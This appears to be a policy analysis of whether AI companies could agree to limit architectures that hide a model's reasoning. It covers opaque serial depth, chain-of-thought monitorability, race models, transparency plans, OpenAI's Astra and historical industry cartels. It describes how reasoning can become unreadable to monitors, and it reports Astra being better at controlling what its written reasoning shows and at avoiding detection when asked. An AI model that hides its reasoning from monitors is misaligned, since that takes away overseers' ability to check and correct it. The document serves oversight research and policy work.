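| Transformer | 2017 | The basic design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 hours |
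| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps internal numbers in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | A better kind of layer | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 19 hours |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Encodes the order of the tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3 hours |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Saves memory during use | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| Higher rotary base frequency | 2023 | Allows longer texts | 1.0 × 10²² | 15 days |
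| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Uses only some parts of the model for each token | 1.2 × 10²³ | 172 days |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compresses the memory that attention needs | 1.6 × 10²³ | 226 days |

The transformer, the most important innovation in the table, also took the least computation. Anyone with eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original paper in an afternoon. But the two designs from 2024 took thousands of times as much computation. Across the whole catalogue, among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the computation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft treaty would allow in a single training run, and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

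Researchers had more chips each year and probably used them because they could, so the growth doesn't prove that good designs are becoming harder to find. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner, so a secret project might need much less compute than the table suggests.

Other gaps in the data have the opposite effect. The estimates leave out unpublished failed experiments, and automated search depends on large numbers of failures. They also leave out most of the later work of confirming that an idea still works in larger models. The catalogue contains no innovations from the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because those companies don't publish enough about how they train their models. It therefore shows how few resources went into published discoveries, which may not be representative of the discoveries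 that companies keep secret.

Scher also notes that a secret project becomes easier to detect once it has to test its designs at a larger scale. A careful defector might stop before that point, keep its promising designs in reserve, and test them at scale only if the agreement collapsed. Its rivals might reasonably suspect it of doing so.

### How long a discovery would stay exclusive

Hiding a project from inspectors is of little use if competitors soon have the same design. Ideas have traditionally spread between AI companies through publications and people who change jobs. Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the movement of staff and interns was an important route, and that talented researchers preferred employers who let them publish because it built their reputations. Automation weakens both routes, since an AI agent doesn't change jobs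 and has no reputation to build. The remaining human researchers can still take a great deal with them when they leave, because an architecture is often simple enough to memorize, unlike a model's parameters, which fill enormous files.

Rumors of discoveries also get out. In *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that many earlier rumors about mathematical breakthroughs at AI companies had turned out to be correct. He also had specific information about a cryptography result that the companies had not yet released. This is good evidence that news of a discovery leaks, and weaker evidence that the method does. A record of accurate rumors also doesn't show how many discoveries never became rumors. Still, a rival who hears that something is possible knows that a search for it is worth paying for.

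In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI twice released the same mathematical result on the same day. On October 26 both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture in computer science (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026). On November 23 both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This theorem means that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

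*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news article (张, 2026), reported that the two VP ≠ VNP releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The results also differ slightly in strength. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the calculation takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for a table with n rows, where c is some positive constant, while OpenAI's has the weaker exponent 5/4. These differences make it unlikely that one company simply copied the other's finished proof.

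The discoveries were further apart than the releases. *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the Dutch site WATTBA, notes that OpenAI dates its proof to November 6. OpenAI therefore held the result for 17 days, then published it within hours of Anthropic's. Anthropic's release may well have prompted OpenAI's. Neither company would publish a forbidden architecture, so nothing would prompt the other to reveal its own version. Two companies could hold the same design for months, each believing it was ahead.

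Searching for an architecture differs from solving these mathematical problems. Mathematicians had stated both problems publicly decades ago, so the companies were aiming at the same target, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. An architecture search has no common target. Liu and colleagues got a different design when they changed the score that guided their search, and companies with different scores, data and chips might also find different ones. But a rival could catch up with any design that is about as good, and there may be many of those.

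Two groups may also arrive at the same idea because of a leak. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) covers a dispute over OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. Leaks and independent discovery would both shorten a defector's lead. A company can try to prevent leaks, but it can't stop a rival from having the same idea.

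If rivals usually find a comparable design within weeks, a developer gains much less from breaking a limit than it might expect. Training a new main model takes long enough that a head start of a few weeks might disappear before the defector had anything to sell. In Gan's game, the defector's share of strategic control would probably fall below the 78% that makes lone defection worthwhile. But a developer that expects its rivals to find the design anyway may see no point in holding back. Quick rediscovery therefore helps an agreement only if the parties can also see that their rivals aren't using what they find.

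### Does it help to know a rival's progress?

In formal models of technology races, competitors take fewer risks when they can see each other's progress, but only under certain conditions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The parameter e measures enmity, so at e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

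Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety the teams choose in three situations. With n teams, the results are as follows, and s never goes above 1:

Nobody knows any team's capability: s = μ / (en)

Each team knows only its own capability, x: s = x / (en − e + 1)

Everyone knows every team's capability: the leader chooses s = Δ / e

Δ is the leader's margin over the team in second place. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

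| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, wide range of capability (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, narrower range (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both examples because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners will decide the race. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is uncommon when capabilities vary widely. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind, however capable both are. Openness is therefore sometimes safer than secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy is safer when enmity is at its highest or capability matters much more than risk-taking.

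In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop this assumption and give luck a role. Two states race, and the probability that state 1 wins is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, even a tiny lead becomes certain victory, and the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the states gain more by cutting corners.

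Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capability reduces risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the one behind has little chance of catching up. But states that learn they are close drop their precautions to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and riskier above that. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95%.

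If the model is a fair guide, openness should make AI development safer in ordinary years, when improvements are small and no single one settles the race. It could make development more dangerous just after a discovery as important as the transformer, when two developers know they are level and both think the next few months will decide the race. An architecture limit would also be hardest to maintain during that period.

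Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented much of this buildup. In another case, information sped up the competition. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the American government that it was narrowly behind, and the United States sped up its delayed satellite program and launched a satellite four months later. These cases show that information about a rival could plausibly slow a race or speed it up, but they are a few selected examples, and the two governments had many other reasons to act as they did.

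The missile case is more worrying for an architecture limit, because a government that wrongly believes its rival has found a forbidden design may start its own secret program, which would then justify the rival's suspicion.

Neither model includes an agreement, so neither can show what happens when parties can't tell whether others are complying. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) comes closer. It models firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rivals', and which all face the same risk of disaster from the most advanced technology. If that risk is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop, as in a stag hunt. When firms can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will stop first. Firms that would all like to stop together may therefore continue for some time.

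Publishing research gives rivals the technology as well as telling them about it, an effect that none of these models include. This narrows the gap between the leader and the rest, and a narrow gap is the dangerous case when information is public. Bostrom was also concerned that openness about code and science could make the race so close that no developer could win it while using a safety method that caused any delay.

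### Plan A's argument for publishing everything

The AI Futures Project proposes to solve this problem by removing the competitive advantage a company could gain from a discovery. Under Plan A's "total research transparency", companies would do all their advanced research in the jointly inspected data centres, and nearly all of it would be open to the public. Anyone could request the code, the experimental results or the written reasoning of the AI systems that did the work. Outsiders could also buy computing time there and run their own tests on the latest models.

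Model parameters, some training data and a few other sensitive details would stay inside. To protect them, the plan limits all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, auctions that capacity and puts a copy of everything that leaves into a free public database. Smuggling out a large model would be slow under this limit, but the limit hardly affects an architecture, which takes up little more space than a long document.

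The AI Futures Project compares this arrangement with three alternatives and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak under each one that allows research to continue:

| Regime | What leaves the research sites | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, to everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models, reports that both governments approve, and researchers when they go home | About 47% |
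| Algorithmic security | Finished models only; researchers and auditors have to stay on site | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No new methods to leak |

The group calls these figures very rough and says that its members aren't security experts. The figures also have no time period attached, although a leak after two years harms a method's owner far less than a leak after two weeks. They are also averages over all kinds of progress. The figure for total transparency is below 100% partly because large datasets would stay inside, so the share for architectures is probably higher than 67%. The comparison is still useful because it suggests that, on these guesses, about a seventh of the secrets would leak even if researchers were confined to the site, and that letting them go home would more than triple the loss.

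Plan A's argument that transparency removes the reason to seek forbidden designs has four premises:

1. Companies race to find better algorithms because unpublished algorithms are their main advantage over competitors.
2. If a company has to share every discovery immediately, a forbidden design gives it no lasting advantage.
3. A company that can see all its rivals' research doesn't need a forbidden project of its own as insurance.
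4. When everyone can study the research, outsiders will notice dangerous practices, and governments will make better rules.

If all four are true, a company that worked on latent reasoning would make its models harder to monitor for a benefit its competitors would share at once. Under filtered transparency, government auditors would see the work but competitors would not, so a company could still hope to profit from an unreadable design and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the design was harmless.

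Companies would fight the plan because, if unpublished algorithms are their main advantage, publication would destroy the most valuable thing many of them own. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show that even a company that supports pacing is reluctant to give competitors useful details. A law could force companies to publish, but they would lobby against it, and a company that expected such a law would have good reason to exploit its secrets before it took effect.

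A shared design can still give its inventor a lasting advantage. Bostrom gives two reasons why inventors can profit from ideas that anyone may use. Competitors need time to copy an idea, and the inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company develops a technique that suits its own deposits. For an AI company, that asset is computing power. If everyone learns of an efficient new architecture on the same day, the company with the most chips can train the largest model with it. Transparency would therefore reduce the incentive to search for better architectures but not eliminate it, and the incentive would remain strongest for the companies with the most chips.

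A rule that denies every company a lasting advantage also denies one to the country whose companies are ahead. The United States would lose much of its lead over China in algorithms, and the AI Futures Project expects large parts of the American government to object. In Gan's game, the weaker party has more to gain from defecting, so sharing the leader's methods should make the weaker party more willing to comply. But the leader would lose by sharing, in large part because such openness between states would harm its security, so it may refuse to sign.

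Covert projects are the main weakness in the claim that companies could stop worrying about their rivals. Transparency covers only research in monitored data centres. A secret project elsewhere, or an outsider that never joined the agreement, could read everything the others published while keeping its own discoveries to itself. The secret project would gain tested designs, including results from training runs too large for it to have hidden.

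It is less clear how far ahead such a project could get. Once it had caught up with published research, it would probably slow down sharply, like the cheating country in Gan's simulation. The AI Futures Project also wants governments to limit the rate of algorithmic progress, so that covert projects have fewer new methods to copy. The group accepts the remaining risk because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects, a political judgment that the leak estimates don't settle.

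Outsiders may miss dangerous practices if companies avoid the experiments that would reveal them. A company that has to publish every result may avoid safety research that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its models deceive people. The AI Futures Project admits that its plan could encourage "safety theater", meaning work that looks reassuring and reveals little. An architecture limit would be especially vulnerable to this, because it takes experiments to show whether a borderline design hides a model's reasoning, and the company that built the design has the least interest in a clear answer. Plan A's open access would partly remedy this, because rivals and academics could buy computing time and run those experiments themselves, if they can afford it and know what to look for.

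## Are AI companies keeping their models' reasoning readable?

AI companies already share a preference for building models that write out their reasoning in words. Nobody enforces this preference, but it is the closest real case to a limit on architecture. Researchers at rival companies proposed it together, and following it means passing up designs that may be cheaper. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that appears to depart from it.

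### How the preference developed

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several safety groups published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote it. The paper's main argument is that a transformer has to write out any long line of reasoning, because results from its higher layers can return to its lower layers only as text.

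Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They also describe a propensity to do so, meaning that models often write out reasoning they could have done silently. A rule about architecture can protect only the necessity, because the propensity depends on training and could fade even if a model's design never changed.

The paper's recommendations were mild. Korbak and colleagues said developers should measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. They suggested that a developer whose new architecture lacked readable reasoning might consider whether to proceed, and document the decision in the system card, the safety report published with a new model. They also warned that a firm commitment to today's chains of thought could rule out useful safety methods, such as training that corrects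 a model's reasoning directly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a norm in its January 2026 *Issue Brief*: "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning", where CoT stands for chain of thought. The preference applies until researchers can learn as much by interpreting a model's internal numbers as they can from its CoT. As an example, the Forum says a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

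That example is easy because "all else equal" decides only between designs that are otherwise equally good, and developers aren't tempted to use a forbidden design that is no better than the permitted ones. The brief has no advice for a developer whose new design is much more capable, and it says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

The Frontier Model Forum also declined to recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought, because companies might then train the models to write reasoning that looks good. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders usually can't check whether the reasoning is readable.

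Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal addresses this problem by asking companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models. Outside evaluators could verify this figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Redwood Research would also like companies to reveal roughly what share of their research computing power, and how many researchers, they devote to architectures that could hide reasoning. Rivals could then see that a company was preparing to abandon readable reasoning before it had a finished model.

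### How opaque serial depth works

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, introduced opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It measures how much sequential reasoning a model can do before it has to produce something readable.

To calculate the depth, a researcher breaks the model down into simple operations on at most two numbers each. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The depth is the number of steps on the longest path from one readable point, such as a written token, to the next.

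Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest possible way to compute the model's output. Researchers usually can't find it, so they report an upper limit instead. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper limit is only 2.6 times as high.

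Redwood Research's detailed version of the measure comes from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Their main addition is a test of what counts as readable. A model's written tokens pass if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, if nobody has since added symbols without a human meaning, and if nobody has changed the model to use the text as a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

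depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many internal numbers the model keeps for each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up.

A hypothetical model with 60 layers and 4,096 internal numbers per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so two passes through all 60 would bring the depth to about 9,840. If the model instead fed its internal numbers back into itself 1,000 times without writing anything, the depth would be about 4.9 million.

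This gap is so large that a limit could plausibly be based on depth. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. A limit of 50,000, for example, would allow years of ordinary growth and still exclude long latent reasoning. Looped transformers are harder to regulate because a developer can add loops a few at a time, and there is no particular number at which a model's reasoning becomes unreadable.

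A developer can calculate a design's depth before training it. An automated search could therefore use almost no compute to reject designs that are too deep, just as Liu and colleagues' search rejected designs that trained too slowly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published a program that automatically calculates upper limits on depth.

The automated searches for linear attention show why such a filter might matter. These designs carry memory from one token to the next, which can give the model another way to reason without writing its reasoning down. In the recurrent networks that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, while in an ordinary transformer it grows only with the logarithm of that length. Sheffield and colleagues found that models using Gated DeltaNet, a relative of the design that ASI-Arch set out to beat, have much more depth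 per layer than standard transformers. They consider the extra depth of Kimi-K3, a recent Chinese open model, somewhat concerning. A search that aims only for attention that needs less compute could accidentally make models' reasoning less readable.

The measure also doesn't detect when training gradually turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, because the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that a developer can know in advance. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores high because of long sequences of trivial operations. They regard this high score as a flaw in their definition. A company whose design exceeded a limit on depth could claim that its score was high for the same reason, and someone would have to judge whether that was true.

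### What readable reasoning costs

The monitorability tax is what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Araujo compare this tax with the benefits to society. They argue that the size of the tax determines whether voluntary agreements, national rules or international agreements are needed.

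If keeping a model's reasoning readable puts a company at only a small competitive disadvantage, companies may accept it voluntarily, since they also benefit from being able to monitor their own models, and they could agree to do so together if competition law allows it. If the disadvantage is larger, a company that accepts it loses customers to one that doesn't, so a government has to impose the same requirement on every company in the country. If it is larger still, the government will worry that foreign developers will overtake its own, and will want other countries to adopt the requirement too.

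OpenAI has measured some of what a company gives up by choosing models that are easier to monitor. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of whether a monitor can work out what a model is doing. OpenAI then trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the computing power of the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could do about as well as a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, the small model used more computing power for each answer, and OpenAI had to accept slightly lower capabilities.

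OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the pattern. The comparison also ignores how long users wait for an answer. More importantly, it shows the disadvantage of choosing one model that reasons in words over another. The tax under an architecture limit would instead be the advantage of the best forbidden design over the best permitted one, and no company has published that figure for a leading model.

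The tax can also change quickly. Better training methods for readable models would lower it, and an automated search that found a much more efficient latent-reasoning design would raise it. If Delaney and colleagues are right, companies could keep to a voluntary norm for years and then need an international agreement within months, though governments usually take much longer to negotiate one.

### What companies have said and done

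Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI said they did not use latent-reasoning architectures in answers to a questionnaire for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers February 16 to March 16. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of the post's author compared the method to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

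METR asked the companies directly about latent reasoning, and a company that lied would have risked being exposed by its own staff. The answers are therefore fairly good evidence of whether the companies' models used latent reasoning, but only during those four weeks.

Many companies have also said that they intend not to put much training pressure on their models' chains of thought. When a grader can see the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Planned Obsolescence notes that multiple companies have reported accidentally letting graders see the reasoning. Their intentions evidently did not prevent this mistake, even though they had nothing to gain from it.

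The first serious test came on September 1, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's next model would make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, which OpenAI used in part of the model. It reduces the computing power needed for each request, which matters because many customers complain about the price of the best models.

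Pachocki did not deny the report, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's main model of 2023. Other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) points out that a model with so little depth would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Astra is therefore at most a small step toward neuralese.

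It may still be a larger step than Pachocki's comparison implies. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They estimate even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when testers ask it to avoid detection. The overview also describes Astra as better aligned and better at staying within its authorized tasks. The system card says OpenAI will not accept further losses in monitorability "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the company did not explain how it would define that limit.

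Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. But neither the 2025 paper nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief sets a firm limit. The paper asked developers to think carefully and document their choice, and the brief stated a preference that a company could weigh against efficiency. On this reading, OpenAI broke no agreement, because there was no agreed limit on depth.

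OpenAI did less well on disclosure. Constantin (2026) observes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the paper that asked developers to report such decisions. The public first heard about OpenAI's decision from an anonymous source, and Pachocki then promised to share more about the architecture later.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. The forum post *What is neuralese?* similarly argues that OpenAI's future models could become unreadable through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. The number of loops may be just a setting that the company can increase. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to respond to a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own. This makes the fear of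 imitation plausible, but it is too early to know whether Astra's competitors will do the same.

The preference did have some influence. OpenAI said it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable, and it defended the model by citing a figure for depth, which Google DeepMind had proposed measuring six months earlier. OpenAI would have had no reason to do either if it didn't care about the norm at all. But the criticism didn't delay the release, and outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI for the figure.

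Google DeepMind handled an unusual design more openly. Its DiffusionGemma, a smaller model released in 2026, revises a draft of its text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates upper limits on the model's depth and concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that different training could change this. Publishing this analysis is close to what Korbak and colleagues asked for, though it is easier to be open about a small model than about a company's main product.

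*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that AI companies report four things: whether a model's written reasoning reads like natural language, whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, how well monitors detect bad behavior, and how much the reasoning helps those monitors. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company reported all four, but each was reported by at least one company. All four are therefore practical to publish, and a company that leaves one out can't easily argue that it is impossible to measure.

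### Readability lost without defection

It is unclear how much of Astra's lost readability comes from its architecture. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper, now works at OpenAI and attributes the decline to the model's greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unknown and think greater depth may well have contributed. Korbak can see evidence they can't, but he works for the company whose decision is in question.

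Running the same model with more or fewer loops could help settle this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with Ouro, a family of open looped models. Only OpenAI, or evaluators it gives access to, could do the same with Astra.

Korbak's explanation has some support. Today's models get much of their intelligence from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training. Larger models do more computation for each token, and OpenAI noted in its 2025 study that this gives them more opportunity to reason in internal numbers instead of words. Readability can therefore decline across the industry as models grow, even if no one adopts a forbidden architecture or breaks a norm. Reinforcement learning seems to have been less harmful, since it did not meaningfully reduce readability in two of OpenAI's large training runs.

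In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could weaken. Astra fits that concern because OpenAI found that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. The most obvious alternative is to interpret a model's internal numbers, but the Frontier Model Forum found in January that this did not yet provide similar insight.

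Training can do further damage. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies what happens when the reward used in training doesn't match what the developer wants, and finds that this too can make reasoning harder to monitor. An architecture limit would prevent only some of these losses:

| Cause of lost readability | Effect on opaque serial depth | Would an architecture limit prevent it? |
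|---|---|---|
| Long latent reasoning | Very large increase | Yes |
| Looped layers | Increase with each loop | Only above an agreed ceiling |
| Accidental grading of the chain of thought | None | Only if it also covers training methods |
| Badly matched rewards | None | Only if it also covers training methods |
| Larger-scale pretraining | Small increase | No |

The last three causes make enforcement harder. If a company's new model is harder to read, rivals can't conclude that the company cheated, and a company that did cheat can blame ordinary progress. A verified figure for depth would help because it isolates the design's contribution.

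They also give companies less reason to keep the limit. A company accepts the monitorability tax to have models it can oversee, and it benefits less if the permitted models also become hard to read. In Gan's example, if the risk of catastrophe under joint restraint rises from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the value of joint restraint drops from 2.5 to 2.2 and the gain from defecting alone rises from 0.7 to 1.0.

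A limit on depth would still protect the longest reasoning, because a transformer has to write it down however good its pretraining. OpenAI's safety overview suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Only tests on finished models can cover those tasks, and Redwood Research's proposal asks for such tests as well as for depth. Before training a model, a company can promise to stay below a certain depth, but not how readable the model will be.

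## Would rival companies keep to a design pact, and may they make one?

The AI industry prefers readable reasoning, but a company can abandon it without penalty. Rivals could go further and sign a pact that forbids certain designs. Manufacturers in other industries have agreed to hold back their products, and some of these agreements lasted for years. Competition authorities later challenged them as illegal, and could do the same to an AI pact even if its purpose were safety.

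### Three pacts on product design

In 1924 the leading light bulb makers, including Philips, Osram and General Electric, met in Geneva and founded the Phoebus cartel. By the following year they had limited household bulbs to 1,000 hours of use, down from the usual 1,500 to 2,000, according to EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History*.

*The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (Conversable Economist, 2014) summarizes the best-known account of how the cartel worked, an article by the historian Markus Krajewski. Each factory regularly sent sample bulbs to a central laboratory in Switzerland and paid a fine if they lasted much longer or shorter than the standard. Compliance was slow and incomplete. Krajewski found that the average life of a standard bulb fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in the financial year 1933–34, which was still a fifth above the limit. Some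 members got around the rule by designing bulbs for a slightly higher voltage than their customers' supply, which made the bulbs last longer.

Profit helped hold the cartel together, as did testing and fines. Customers had to replace their bulbs more often, and the members also shared patents and divided up markets, so a company that left would have lost much more than it gained from selling longer-lasting bulbs. Wikiwand's *Phoebus cartel* notes that the members meant the cartel to last until 1955, but it stopped operating when war broke out in 1939. Phoebus was openly registered as a Swiss company, but much of the detail became public only later, through an American antitrust case against General Electric and a British government inquiry. The inquiry's 1951 report accepted a 1,000-hour bulb life as a reasonable compromise, because a longer-lasting filament gives less light for the same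 electricity, which shows that a design limit can have a respectable technical reason and still benefit the companies that set it.

In the second case, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls for cars. According to the complaint, they agreed to install new devices only on a common date and shared the relevant patents without charge, so none of them could profit by inventing something first. The companies settled later that year through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. They admitted nothing, and the allegations never went to trial. The decree barred them from restraining one another's research on pollution controls and made them license the patents to anyone free of charge.

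California law had given the carmakers a reason to wait, because it required exhaust devices only after the state had approved at least two. In 1964 California approved four, all from outside suppliers. The carmakers then announced that they could fit their own devices to 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible. Los Angeles County officials had become suspicious of the delays, and in 1965 they asked the Justice Department to investigate.

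The third pact was about the tanks that hold AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars can inject into their exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A larger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. From 2009 to 2014 they had also assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had told the Commission about the cartel.

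The German pact had no laboratory or schedule of fines, but the companies' engineers met regularly, and each company could learn a rival's tank size from the finished car. Each also saved money and space by fitting smaller tanks.

In these three cases, the group profited from holding back. An architecture limit would usually cost its members money, because they would give up a cheaper or more capable design. The cases therefore probably make compliance look easier than it would be in AI. They are also a biased sample, since a pact that collapsed within months would have left little for investigators to find.

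### What makes a cartel stable

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler tried to explain why some cartels hold and others collapse. Each member of a price-fixing cartel could earn more by secretly undercutting the agreed price, so the members have to police one another. Stigler treated this policing mainly as a problem of detection. A company can't see its rivals' secret discounts, but if it loses more customers than chance would explain, a rival is probably cheating.

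According to Stigler's argument and later work on repeated games, a cartel is likely to last when it has few members, cheating is easy to see, punishment is quick, and new competitors enter the market slowly.

AI developers come closest to meeting the first condition. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train most of the leading American models, so a pact on scaling up new designs could start with about as many members as Phoebus, though a pact on searching for new designs would need far more.

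Cheating is much harder to detect. A Phoebus member could test a rival's bulb by leaving it switched on, but a customer can't check an AI model's architecture by using it. Stigler's indirect method also works badly here, because AI companies gain and lose customers with every release, so a sudden loss is weak evidence that a rival has cheated. A secret architecture is also easier to hide than a secret discount. A company has to tell buyers about a discount to benefit from it, and the more buyers it tells, the more likely its rivals are to hear. A company with a forbidden architecture only has to offer a better or cheaper model. Its employees may still talk, as an anonymous source did about OpenAI's Astra.

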